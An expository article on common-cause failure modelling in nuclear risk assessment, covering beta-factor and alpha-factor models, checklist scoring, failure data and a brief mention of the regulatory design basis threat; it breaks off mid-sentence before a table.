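# Common-cause failure in nuclear risk assessment and the deliberate attacker as its extreme case

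## Redundant safety trains and why they fail together

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay, and cooling equipment must carry that heat away. Designers therefore install several parallel sets of pumps, valves, power supplies and controls. Each set is a *train*, able to perform the safety function alone or with some of the others (instrumentation engineers speak of channels or divisions). If one train breaks down, another takes over. This arrangement is vulnerable to *common-cause failure* (CCF), in which two or more components fail from one shared cause within the period when the plant needs them. Risk analysts have been estimating how often this happens since the 1970s. A deliberate attacker seems to be the extreme case, a single cause that defeats every train at once, but how well the comparison holds depends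 on what analysts count as a shared cause and which causes their CCF models leave out.

### Trains and the single-failure criterion

For example, a simple cooling system might have one water tank and two trains, A and B, that draw from it. Each train has a pump that must start and a valve that must open. Either train can deliver enough water by itself.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) legally requires this kind of redundancy. Its General Design Criteria, an appendix to the reactor licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, use nearly the same wording for residual heat removal, emergency core cooling, containment heat removal and cooling water. Each system must have enough redundancy to do its job "assuming a single failure", whether it has only the plant's own power or only grid power. Engineers call this the single-failure criterion. To apply it, a reviewer removes one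 component on paper, checks that the rest of the system still performs its function, and puts the component back before removing the next.

The example passes for its pumps and valves, but the tank is a less clear case. A tank is a passive component, with no moving part that has to act, and the NRC says its criteria have not yet settled the question of designing against single failures of such components in fluid systems.

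Criterion 21 sets stricter requirements for the protection system, the instruments and logic that detect trouble and start the safety equipment. No single failure may disable it, and technicians must be able to take a channel out of service without losing the minimum redundancy, unless the owner can show acceptable reliability another way. If a system had only two channels and one failed while the other was out for testing, no working channel would remain, which is one reason designers commonly fit three or four.

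The NRC's definition of a single failure includes multiple failures that result from a single occurrence. The NRC has not applied this literally, which could rule out any pair of identical pumps, since one occurrence could disable both. The introduction to the criteria lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the questions still open for protection and reactivity control systems. Criterion 22 requires diversity, meaning equipment of different design for the same function, only "to the extent practical". Criterion 17 requires two physically independent circuits from the grid but allows them to share a switchyard. A plant can therefore satisfy the rules and still lose both trains to one cause. Because the single-failure criterion is a yes-or-no test, a pass does not show whether that loss is likely once in a thousand years or once in ten million.

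### Fault trees, cut sets and the arithmetic of redundancy

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, to estimate how often a plant would suffer damage, based on the failure probabilities of its parts. They list initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree then branches at each safety function according to whether the function works. Each branch has a fault tree, which starts with the function's failure and works down to the broken parts that could cause it.

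For the example, the top of the fault tree is "no water delivered". That happens if the tank is empty, or if trains A and B both fail. Train A fails if its pump does not start or its valve does not open, and the same goes for train B. The entries at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are *basic events*. Boolean algebra turns the tree into a list of *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to defeat the function. Here there are five:

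- the empty tank, by itself
- pump A and pump B
- pump A and valve B
- valve A and pump B
- valve A and valve B

Each basic event needs a probability. For standby equipment this is mostly an *unavailability*, the fraction of time the component could not do its job if needed. Suppose a train develops a hidden fault about once every fifty months, and a crew tests it every month. On average the fault goes undetected for half a month, so the train is out of action for half a month in fifty, and its unavailability is 0.01. Time spent on repair and maintenance increases the unavailability.

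If the pump accounts for 0.007 of that 0.01 and the valve for 0.003, then, leaving the tank aside, the four pairs of failures contribute 0.000049, 0.000021, 0.000021 and 0.000009. The total is 0.0001, or 0.01 times 0.01. A third train of the same quality would bring the figure down to 0.000001. By this arithmetic, every extra train reduces the figure by a factor of a hundred, and adding enough pumps would seem to make a reactor safe.

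The multiplication is only legitimate if the trains fail independently. Write A for the failure of train A and B for the failure of train B. The two events are independent if P(AB) = P(A)P(B), and dependent if P(AB) ≠ P(A)P(B). The formula that holds in every case is P(AB) = P(A)P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability that B has failed given that A has. In principle dependence can help. A crew that finds A broken and immediately inspects B may push the joint probability below the product. The worry is about the other direction. If B turns out to have failed on one in ten of the occasions when A has, the joint probability is 0.001, ten times the figure for independent trains. Suppose further that C has failed on half of the occasions when A and B both have. Three trains then fail together with probability 0.0005, which is five hundred times the 0.000001 that the simple multiplication gave.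 The third train has halved the risk, when the designer thought it would divide it by a hundred. (These conditional probabilities are invented, for illustration.)

Analysts represent such dependence in a fault tree by adding basic events that each disable several components at once. In *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a comparison of nuclear and aerospace practice, Stott, Britton and colleagues analyze a system of three identical components, two of which must function. Without common causes, it has three minimal cut sets: A and B, A and C, and B and C. They then divide each component's failure according to which other components fail from the same cause, so A can fail alone, with B only, with C only, or with both. This gives seven minimal cut sets: the three pairs of independent failures, three shared events that each disable two components, and one shared event that disables all three.

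Four of those seven cut sets consist of one event, whose probability is not multiplied by that of a second failure. If each component fails independently with probability 0.01, the three pairs together contribute 0.0003. A single shared event with probability 0.001 contributes more than three times as much. Analysts rarely have enough joint failures at one plant to estimate that probability directly, so they use beta-factor and alpha-factor models to derive it from a component's total failure probability and pooled records.

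Studies of whole plants support the arithmetic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) that most of the recently completed assessments had found common-cause failures to be significant contributors to the frequency of core damage. The NRC notes in a report on how its inspectors grade lapses at operating plants that a raised potential for CCF often makes up a substantial part of a lapse's risk significance.

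### What counts as a common-cause failure

Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that, after almost five decades of analysis, the field still has no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure. Among the several definitions they list, the one for the nuclear industry is the Nuclear Energy Agency's from 2004: a dependent failure in which two or more component fault states exist at the same time, or within a short interval, as the direct result of a shared cause. NASA's 2002 risk guide also includes components that are merely unavailable, and it uses the whole mission as the time window.

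US nuclear practice follows NUREG/CR-5485, the guidelines that Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall wrote for the NRC in 1998. An event has to meet four criteria to count as a CCF:

1. Two or more components fail or are degraded. Deficiencies that would have led to failure, had a demand come, are included.
2. The failures fall within a period short enough to put the success of the mission assumed in the PRA in doubt.
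3. They result from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. They occur within the established component boundary.

The last criterion matters because it determines which failures count against a component. If an analyst defines a pump's boundary to exclude its power supply, the analyst must not record a dead power supply as a pump failure, because the fault tree includes the supply separately.

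The same guidelines define the *common-cause component group* as the set of components that the analyst treats as liable to fail from the same cause. According to the NRC's summary, the members are usually similar in characteristics such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. In the example, the two pumps would form one group and the two valves another. A pump and a valve would normally not share a group, although one bad maintenance crew could damage both.

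NUREG/CR-5485 uses an example of two relief valves to separate the two ideas in the third criterion. A relief valve should open when the pressure reaches a set value. Suppose a crew set both valves incorrectly because it followed the same faulty procedure for each. The *root cause* of each valve's failure is the incorrect setting. The *coupling factor* is the shared procedure, which exposed both valves to that cause. If a different crew had set the second valve from a correct, separately written procedure, the root cause would still have existed but would have disabled only one valve.

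Shared design, location, manufacturer and maintenance staff are coupling factors. A plant can reduce either the causes of failures or the coupling between trains. Better training makes wrong valve settings rarer. Assigning the valves to two crews doesn't change how often settings are wrong, but it makes wrong settings less likely to occur in pairs. Diversity and separation, such as placing trains in different rooms or on different supplies, also reduce coupling. Analysts generally treat fully diverse components as not susceptible to CCF, but the IAEA warns that two machines of different design may contain identical parts.

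### Functional dependence, cascades and the residue

Trains can also fail together in ways that analysts do not call common-cause failure. If both pumps draw current from the same electrical bus, the loss of the bus stops both, though neither pump is broken. This is *functional dependence*. It needs no special model in the fault tree, because the analyst enters the same basic event, "bus fails", under both trains, and the Boolean algebra then yields a minimal cut set containing only that event.

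In a *cascading failure*, the breakdown of one component causes the next to break down. For example, pump A stops, and pump B overheats because it has to deliver twice the flow. Or a pipe bursts in train A, and the water floods the motor of train B. In a CCF, a shared cause breaks each pump directly. The Nuclear Energy Agency's definition uses the word "direct" to exclude cascades.

Whether a failure counts as a CCF depends on how analysts draw the fault tree as much as on the physics. According to the IAEA, the CCF events in a plant model represent dependencies that analysts consider potentially significant and whose mechanisms the event trees and fault trees do not already contain. Whenever analysts can identify a specific mechanism, the IAEA advises them to model it explicitly. It cites the study of the Surry plant in Virginia, where analysts recognised that steam could collect in the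 pumps of all three trains of the auxiliary feedwater system and stop them from moving water. Electric motors drove two of the pumps and a steam turbine drove the third, but this difference offered no obvious protection. The analysts gave steam binding its own term in the fault tree, so the general CCF events in that model no longer had to cover it. They would have counted the danger twice if they had also kept steam-binding incidents in the records from which they estimated the CCF probability, and omitted it altogether if they had removed those incidents without adding the term.

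In a PRA, CCF is a residual category covering the shared causes that remain after analysts have modelled individually all those they know how to. It excludes large external causes, which are modelled separately with their own frequencies, although they can disable several trains as completely as any CCF. For an earthquake, the analyst estimates how often the ground at the site shakes with a given strength and how likely each component is to fail at that strength, then calculates the joint failures from those estimates. Fire analysis similarly traces where a fire may start and which cables and cabinets it can reach.

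Inconsistent terminology can obscure which causes a common-cause failure (CCF) figure covers. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* gives "internal events" as a cautionary example. Some studies include fires and floods inside the plant under that name, others exclude them, and some never define the term. To interpret a CCF figure, a reader therefore needs to know which causes the analyst put elsewhere in the model. The figure depends on the particular fault tree and records used, and it should shrink as analysts model more causes separately.

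Analysts face the same choice with an attacker. They can include the attacker in the residue, along with wrongly set valves, or model the attacker as a separate cause, like an earthquake. They estimate the residue from past failures, but for a separate cause they must describe how often it occurs and what it does to each component.

### How the methods developed

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to Stott and colleagues. Reactor analysts later adopted the technique, and WASH-1400, the US reactor safety study published in 1975, combined it with event trees and the idea of "common mode" failure. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, an early critic of the study's numbers for such failures, called the validity of the procedure "extremely weak". Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model in 1975 as well. Shock models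 followed in 1977, when Vesely adapted earlier mathematics by Marshall and Olkin, and the alpha-factor model came in the 1980s. In 1988 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US utilities, brought these methods together in a joint guide, NUREG/CR-4780, which the guidelines of 1998 updated. NRC staff have since discussed revising the guidance on component groups and on failures that cross from one reactor unit to another, partly because present practice may overestimate CCF in some cases. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a technique that explicitly includes the causes of failure in the estimation of CCF parameters, whereas earlier parametric models largely pooled them into one number.

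### The attacker in the regulations

Deliberate acts come under separate rules. The NRC's *Radiological sabotage* entry covers any deliberate act against a licensed plant or transport, or a component of one, that could directly or indirectly endanger public health and safety by exposure to radiation. Since 1979, the NRC's regulations have also included a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers that a plant's physical protection must be able to defeat with high assurance. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Purpose and scope* section of the security rules listed assault by trained groups with inside help, an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attack. The list describes capabilities but gives no frequencies, so an analyst cannot copy it into a PRA, which needs a frequency for every initiating event.

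## The beta-factor model

In the cooling example, each train was unavailable 1 percent of the time, and multiplying gave a probability of 0.0001 that both were unavailable at once. To correct that figure, an analyst needs to know what share of each train's 1 percent comes from causes that also disable the other train. Fleming's beta-factor model expresses that share as a single fraction. Rausand and Lundteigen call the model perhaps the most common approach to CCF across industries.

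### One fraction and how to estimate it

Let Qt be a component's total failure probability, meaning the probability that one given component fails from any cause. Fleming divided it in two. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that the component shares with the other members of its common-cause component group. The rest comes from causes that affect it alone:

Qt = (1 − β)Qt + βQt

Fleming's other assumption is drastic. Whenever a shared cause strikes, every member of the group fails. For a group of m components, the basic events in the fault tree then have these probabilities:

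- Q1 = (1 − β)Qt, for one given component failing alone
- Qk = 0, for a shared event that fails only some of the group (1 < k < m)
- Qm = βQt, for a shared event that fails all m

In the earlier fault tree with three components and seven minimal cut sets, the three shared events that each disable two components drop out.

For a pair of trains, analysts can estimate β by counting past failures. If n1 is the number of events in which one component failed alone, and n2 the number in which both failed from a shared cause, then

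β = 2n2 / (n1 + 2n2)

The 2s appear because β is a fraction of failed components, and each double event contributes two of them. In an invented example, crews tested a pair of pumps 2,000 times. They found one pump failed on 38 occasions, and both failed from the same cause once. That makes 40 failed pumps in 4,000 pump tests, so Qt is 0.01. Two of the 40 failed in the shared event, so β is 2/40, or 0.05. βQt is therefore 0.0005, which matches one double failure in 2,000 tests. An analyst who counted events instead of pumps would get a β of 1/39, about 0.026, and would estimate double failures at roughly half the observed rate.

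With so few double failures, the estimate is fragile. One more in the same record would raise β to 4/42, or 0.095.

### The floor under redundancy

With Qt = 0.01 and β = 0.05, each train fails alone with probability 0.0095, and a shared cause fails both with probability 0.0005. If either train can do the job, the probability of losing the function is

[(1 − β)Qt]² + βQt = 0.00009 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.00059

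This is almost six times the figure for independent trains. A third train turns the square into a cube and leaves the second term as it was:

| Identical trains, one needed | If independent | With β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000500 |

Adding identical trains cannot reduce the probability of system failure below βQt. When trains A and B have both failed, train C has also failed in about 85 percent of cases, because a shared cause usually made the first two fail. Even at β = 0.01, the probability that both trains in a two-train system fail is about 0.0002, double what it would be if the failures were independent.

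Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term is also the same however many channels the system needs. If the plant required two of its three trains, the independent term would rise to three times 0.0095², or 0.00027, while the shared term would stay at 0.0005, giving a total of 0.00077.

Designers can still lower the floor by weakening the coupling between trains, which reduces β, or by testing more often. Testing twice as often would halve the shared term and cut the independent term to about a quarter. Better components are less certain to lower the floor. If a new bearing halves Qt to 0.005 by removing only faults that affect one pump at a time, the shared 0.0005 remains and the true β rises to 0.1. An analyst who kept the old β of 0.05 would calculate a floor of 0.00025, half the true value. Because β is a ratio, a low value may only mean that the pumps often fail independently.

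### When a shared cause disables only some trains

Fleming's second assumption introduces no error for two components, because any failure they share disables both. In larger groups it does, because a shared failure can disable only some of the components. In their guidelines for the NRC, Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall found the model only slightly conservative for up to three or four trains and conservative beyond that.

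The error comes from counting partial failures as total ones. For example, a group of four pumps might have a record of 36 single failures and two events in which a shared cause disabled two pumps each. The shared events account for 4 of the 40 failed pumps, so β is 0.1. The analyst then assigns a probability of 0.1Qt to losing all four pumps, although no event in the record disabled more than two.

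Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, measured the size of this error. They tested several estimation methods on computer-generated failure records, for which they knew the true probabilities. They judged the beta factor valid for two units and adequate for three, but it performed badly for groups of five. In one set of runs, each unit had one chance in ten of failing when a shock hit the system, and no shock was certain to fail them all. The average estimate of the probability of losing all five was several thousand times too high. When they made failures of two, three and all five units more frequent, a pattern that they said occurs in practice, the overestimate for all five shrank to about fortyfold. The error therefore depends on how often a shared cause fails every unit, as well as on the size of the group. Even with three units, one combination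 of settings without shocks that were certain to fail every unit produced errors of 18 to 79 times the true value.

Although the beta-factor model is called conservative, it can also underestimate the probability of system failure when a system needs more than one train. Suppose shared causes disable three pumps two at a time, each of the three pairs with probability 0.0001, and never all three. Each pump belongs to two pairs, so its shared failure probability is 0.0002, which the beta-factor model uses as the probability of losing all three. This is too high if the plant needs only one pump, since shared causes never disable all three, but too low if it needs two, since losing any pair is then enough to defeat the system and the three pairs' probabilities add up to 0.0003.

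The model is also harder to apply to unequal components, because Fleming defined β for identical ones. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the components' failure rates. This may be adequate when the rates are of the same order of magnitude, but otherwise the result can be unrealistic. For example, if one component fails two hundred times as often as the other and β is 0.1, the calculated common-cause failure rate exceeds the more reliable component's total failure rate.

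Analysts accept these limitations mainly because records of joint failures are scarce. Kelly and Hemphill note that when no such records exist but the failure rate of a single unit is known, an expert has to supply only one number, and asking each expert for several is costly. Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, adds that the model's pessimism makes it suitable for a rough first assessment of highly redundant systems. If a plant's estimated risk is acceptable even when every shared failure is assumed to disable all the redundant units, there may be little reason to refine the estimate. Otherwise, the analyst can use a model with several parameters, such as the alpha-factor model, which represents partial failures separately.

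### Scoring a design

An analyst with no joint failures to count can derive β from the system's design and operation. In one method from the 1980s, the analyst rates 19 defences, such as functional diversity and maintenance, between zero and one, and multiplies the ratings to get β. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, show the weakness of multiplying. If 18 defences are almost worthless, each rated 0.99, and the last is rated 0.1, β is only 0.083.

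The checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 uses addition. The analyst grades eight sub-factors from *a* (worst) to *e* (best), adds the corresponding scores and divides the sum by 50,000:

| Sub-factor | Score at worst grade | Score at best grade | Most it can add to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 3000 | 10 | 0.060 |
| Separation | 2400 | 8 | 0.048 |
| Similarity, complexity, analysis and environmental control (each) | 1750 | 6 | 0.035 |
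| Training | 1500 | 5 | 0.030 |
| Environmental tests | 1200 | 4 | 0.024 |

Each step up in grade cuts the score to roughly a quarter of its previous value. According to Zitrou, this reflects an assumption that defences become harder to improve as they get better.

The British firm AEA Technology built the scheme into its Unified Partial Method (UPM), which has slightly different names for some of the items. Zitrou works through a UPM example with three identical components, of which two must function. The system gets the worst grade for redundancy and diversity (a single item), the second-worst for separation, and middling or good grades for the rest. The scores add up to 2,555, which makes β 0.051. Over 90 percent of the total comes from the first two items, so the designer can see where a change would lower β most. Complete diversity, with the other grades unchanged, would bring β down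 to 0.016.

Operators of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had a particular reason to score their systems, because the fleet is small and many of its components exist nowhere else. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014) tried to work from the fleet's own records in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, and for several component types their preliminary results included no shared failures of three or more components. They were studying alternatives to UPM for EDF Energy, the operator, because it had drawn criticism. UPM's weights came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, so they had little connection to operating experience, and the method does not distinguish running from standby equipment. One comparison they cite found UPM figures significantly higher than figures derived from plant data.

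IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, contains a related checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions. Twenty concern physical design, including separation and diversity, three analysis, ten people and procedures, and four the environment. The resulting β lies between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic that processes signals, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous even to designers and that nobody has explained the scores. Improving one or two items may also leave β unchanged, which gives engineers little incentive to make improvements.

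### Why the worst possible score is 0.3

If a system gets the worst grade on all eight of Humphreys' items, the scores add up to 15,100 and β is 0.302. The best grades on all eight give a total of 51 and a β of 0.001. So even for identical pumps in one room, with poor procedures, untrained crews and no control of the environment, an analyst using this checklist would conclude that seven in ten pump failures affect only one pump. With Qt at 0.01, the floor on that pump system's failure probability would be 0.003.

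The limit comes from how engineers calibrated the checklist. Zitrou explains that they chose the scores so that the two extremes would agree with observations and generally accepted values for β. The scores are also added together, so no one weakness can dominate the total. A system with the worst grade for separation and the best for everything else would score 2,443, which gives a β of just under 0.05.

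Anyone who uses these scores therefore assumes that the causes at work are the usual mixture of design errors, maintenance slips and harsh conditions that produced the observed values. In that mixture, most failures affect a single component. A cause that disabled every pump whenever it disabled any would have a β of one, which no combination of grades can produce. The grades describe the system's defences, but not how powerful a cause is or whether those defences were meant to stop that kind of cause.

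### Digital safety systems

When Shorthill and colleagues adapted the checklist to software, they found its maximum beta of 0.3 too low. Redundant processors in a digital safety system often run identical programs, so the team expected shared failures to outnumber independent ones. They widened the range to 0.001 to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity. They also replaced separation with "input similarity", since moving a processor to another room does not by itself change how its program behaves.

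Their test case was the automatic shutdown function of a reactor with four divisions. Each division has two processors that read its sensors and decide whether the reactor should trip. All eight processors are identical, but the two in each division also share a location and a set of inputs. The standard beta-factor model has no place for this, because a component belongs to one group only. The team used a version that Kančev and Čepin published in 2012, in which a component can belong to several groups, each with its own β, and the fractions add up. (If they add up to more than one, the analyst has to rescale them.)

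For all eight processors, β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. For the pair within a division, it was 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. The two software fractions sum to 0.997, so a processor fails alone in the remaining 0.3 percent of software failures. The team took the total software failure probability of one processor to be about 0.00019, so the probability that software fails all eight together is about 0.00008.

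Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, made this kind of estimate part of a wider risk-assessment platform at Idaho National Laboratory. They offer it as an alternative to a 2021 procedure from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. In that procedure, the analyst assumes that a software CCF disables the whole system with probability one and calculates how much the plant's risk would rise. Bao and colleagues argue that this worst-case assumption may understate the safety gained by replacing analog equipment. Their case for a lower figure depends on how far one trusts the scores. Humphreys' range matched published values for hardware, but Shorthill and colleagues had too few records of software failures to check theirs. Their figure of 0.429 rests on engineering judgment and the limits they chose for the scale.

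## The alpha-factor model and its data

The beta-factor model treats a shared cause that disables two of four pumps as if it had disabled all four. Analysts who have records of such partial failures can instead use a separate parameter for each number of failed components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use either the alpha-factor model or the multiple Greek letter model for this. Both build on the simpler basic parameter model.

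### Three probabilities instead of seven

Three pumps can fail in seven combinations: A, B or C alone, any of the three pairs, or all three. An analyst could give each combination its own probability, but would seldom have enough data to estimate all seven. The *basic parameter model* reduces the number by assuming symmetry, which means that the probability of a combination depends only on how many components it contains. Losing A and B to one cause is then as likely as losing B and C.

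Let Qk be the probability of a basic event that disables one particular set of k components. For three pumps the analyst needs only Q1, Q2 and Q3, and the total failure probability of pump A is

Qt = Q1 + 2Q2 + Q3

The 2 appears because A belongs to two pairs. In a group of m components, each Qk enters the sum C(m − 1, k − 1) times, which is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 components that fail with A from the other m − 1. Symmetry reduces the number of probabilities the analyst needs, and the reduction grows quickly with the size of the group. For eight identical components, the analyst needs eight probabilities instead of one for each of the 255 combinations that can fail.

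The symmetry assumption suits identical pumps in similar rooms, maintained by the same crew. It fits less well if A and B share a room and C is in another, because a burst pipe beside A threatens B more than C. Q2 is then an average that is too low for the pair A and B and too high for the other two pairs.

To estimate Qk directly, an analyst would divide the number of failures of size k by the number of opportunities for them. That requires knowing how often crews tested the whole group, including the tests that went well, but incident reports mostly describe the failures. The Greek letter and alpha-factor models avoid this problem by taking Qt from ordinary reliability records and using the scarce records of shared failures only to split it by failure size.

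### Greek letters and alpha factors

The *multiple Greek letter model* extends the beta factor. Here β is the fraction of a component's failure probability that it shares with at least one other component. Of that shared part, a fraction γ (gamma) involves at least two others, and a group of four needs a further letter, δ (delta). For three pumps:

- Q1 = (1 − β)Qt
- Q2 = ½β(1 − γ)Qt
- Q3 = βγQt

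If γ is one, Q2 vanishes and Fleming's original model returns.

The *alpha-factor model* counts events instead of failed components. Let nk be the number of failure events in which exactly k components of the group failed. Then

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

and the alphas add up to one. For the invented pump record used earlier, α1 is 38/39 and α2 is 1/39, or about 0.026, compared with a β of 0.05.

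Counting events makes the uncertainty easier to handle. Each event falls into exactly one category, so the counts follow a multinomial distribution and standard statistical methods apply. Three pumps that fail together are one observation of a shared cause, and counting them as three overstates the amount of data.

### Why the test schedule changes the answer

An analyst has to convert the alphas back into probabilities for the fault tree, and the conversion depends on how crews test the equipment. Under *non-staggered* testing they test the whole group in one session. Under *staggered* testing they test one component at a time, at intervals, and if it fails they promptly test the others. The formulas are:

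- non-staggered: Qk = k αk Qt / [C(m − 1, k − 1) αt], where αt = α1 + 2α2 + … + mαm
- staggered: Qk = αk Qt / C(m − 1, k − 1)

Suppose crews test each of two pumps 1,000 times. If they always test the pumps together, they have 1,000 opportunities to find a shared failure. If they test one pump one week and the other the next, they have 2,000, because a test of either pump can reveal it. Both schedules give 2,000 opportunities to find single failures. Staggered testing will therefore produce about twice as many recorded double failures for the same two pumps, and the analyst has to correct for this. For events that disable k components, the count is higher by a factor of k.

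Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, applied this to emergency diesel generators, which power the safety equipment when the grid fails. US plants stagger their tests so that one generator always remains available, and if one fails the operators must establish within 24 hours that the other still works. In the records that Degonish used, about 145 single failures to start stood against one double failure in a pair, so α2 is 0.0068. With a total failure probability of 0.00222 per generator, the staggered formula gives 0.000015 for losing both. If the same record had come from simultaneous tests, the answer would be 0.000030. (Degonish's table of example probabilities shows half the correct value wherever it uses the non-staggered formula, apparently because the calculation left out the factor k.)

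The choice between the formulas for staggered and non-staggered testing is fairly clear for diesel generators but not for many other components, because the database does not record how crews were testing the equipment when they found the failure. A single US plant may use both schedules, and some plants stagger their tests without checking the other components after a failure, which fits neither formula.

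### Three feedwater pumps

In their 1998 guidelines for the NRC, Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall work through an auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply stops. Its three pumps each have a total failure probability of 0.00165. The analysts put α2 at 0.0609 and α3 at 0.0479, which leaves 0.8912 for α1. The two formulas then give:

| Basic event | Staggered | Non-staggered |
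|---|---|---|
| One given pump alone (Q1) | 0.00147 | 0.00127 |
| One given pair (Q2) | 0.000050 | 0.000087 |
| All three pumps (Q3) | 0.000079 | 0.00020 |

If the pumps failed independently, the probability that all three would be out of action would be 0.00165 cubed, or 0.0000000045. The estimate for staggered testing, in which one shared cause disables all three, is more than 17,000 times higher.

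The example also shows how the extra parameters change the results. Under staggered testing, the same pumps have a β of 0.109, the sum of α2 and α3, and a γ of 0.44. An analyst who used the beta factor alone would put the probability of losing all three pumps to a shared cause at 0.00018, more than twice the alpha-factor result. If the plant needed two pumps, the beta-factor model would instead underestimate the probability of system failure, at about 0.00019 compared with 0.00024 when the analyst includes the three ways of losing a pair.

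For the whole feedwater system, the guidelines report a mean unavailability of 0.000205. Minimal cut sets that contain at least one common-cause event contribute over 93 percent of it. In the guidelines' own table, cut sets made up only of independent failures account for 6.5 percent of the total, about 0.000013, so an analyst who left out the common-cause events would underestimate the unavailability by a factor of about 15. The guidelines overstate this error as two orders of magnitude.

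That is still a large error, though far smaller than the 17,000 for the pumps alone. Three separate pump failures contribute only about 0.000000003, so nearly all of the 0.000013 must come from other combinations of failures. Those combinations limit how low the system's figure can go, however small the pumps' contribution, so a ratio calculated for one group of components is a poor guide to the ratio for the system.

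### From incident reports to impact vectors

Estimating the alphas requires knowing how many components failed in each event, which incident reports often leave unclear. For example, a crew may find one generator broken and four others with the same defect at an earlier stage, or two pumps that failed a week apart for possibly related reasons.

Analysts record such an event as an *impact vector*, a list of weights (F1, F2, …, Fm) in which Fk is the probability that the event amounts to a failure of exactly k components. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) traces the technique to the 1988 joint NRC-EPRI guide. To estimate the alphas, analysts add up the vectors of all the events, so the nk need not be whole numbers.

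Two of the diesel events in Degonish's paper show how this works. In 2014, a manufacturing fault disabled two generators in a group of three. Nothing about the count was in doubt, and the vector is (0, 1, 0). In 2008, poor maintenance disabled one generator in a group of five and degraded the other four. The analysts gave each degraded generator a value of 0.1, meaning roughly one chance in ten that it would have failed if the plant had needed it. The number of failures in the group is then one plus however many of the four would have failed:

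| Generators failed | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.2916 |
| 3 | 0.0486 |
| 4 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 0.0001 |

So the event is recorded as 0.0001 of a failure of all five generators. This figure comes from multiplying four factors of 0.1, one for each degraded generator, which assumes they would have failed independently. But the same maintenance had degraded all four. If they would have failed together or not at all, the weight for losing all five would be 0.1, a thousand times higher. The incident report isn't enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

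Analysts also use multipliers to account for further judgments. A shared-cause factor expresses how confident they are that the failures had one cause, and a timing factor expresses whether the failures happened close enough together to matter for the mission in the risk assessment. Both were 1 for all six diesel events Degonish lists. An analyst who borrows an event for a particular plant can also use an applicability factor. If the event began with a type of fuel filter the plant lacks, the factor might be zero. If the plant has a similar filter but inspects it more often, the analyst might choose 0.5, so that the event counts as half an event.

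### Moving data between groups of different sizes

Analysts can use a failure at a plant with five generators to assess a plant with two, but they first have to convert the record to the smaller group size. This conversion, called *mapping down*, is done by counting. Three generators form three possible pairs, each of which could represent the two-generator plant. When two of the three fail, one pair contains both failed units and the other two contain one each, so the 2014 event counts as one-third of a double failure and two-thirds of a single failure. The same method converts the event at the five-generator plant to 0.046 of a double failure and 0.468 of a single one.

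*Mapping up* to a larger group requires a guess about components that did not exist. If both generators in a pair failed, would a third have failed as well? Analysts answer with a factor ρ (rho), the probability that the cause would also have disabled any one additional component. A double failure in a pair then counts as ρ² of a complete failure in a group of four. (The exception is a lethal shock, which by definition fails every component and counts in full at any size.)

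Ma, Atwood and Schroeder note that some analysts had early doubts about mapping up. The recommended maximum for ρ was originally 0.85, but this was found to be very conservative and was lowered to 0.50 in a 2003 update. At the maximum, one double failure now counts as 0.25 of a fourfold failure, down from 0.72. The estimated frequency of losing four trains can therefore fall by almost two-thirds with the same plant events.

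### The US database and its estimates

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the US database of common-cause failures for the NRC. The Nuclear Energy Agency coordinates a counterpart, the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange. The first published US version, in 1998, covered events from 1980 to 1995, which analysts had found in a component reliability database and in the reports that plants must file with the NRC. Two analysts check the coding of each event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience from risk assessments, and outside experts make a final review. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2021 that two competent people can still read the same event differently.

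The laboratory has repeatedly dropped the oldest data. Successive updates started from 1985, 1991 and 1997, because the earlier years had many more shared failures. The latest estimates use data from 2006 to 2020. A later starting date excludes problems that plants have since fixed, but also some of the few severe events.

With so little data for any one type of component, the analysts combine its record with a *prior distribution*, a starting estimate that they derive from a broader set of events. The generic prior for pairs has a mean α2 of 0.0205. It carries the weight of about 23 imaginary failure events, of which 0.47 are double. The analyst adds these to the real counts and recalculates the fraction. Degonish's figures for pairs of diesel generators, with the counts treated as coming from staggered tests, show the effect:

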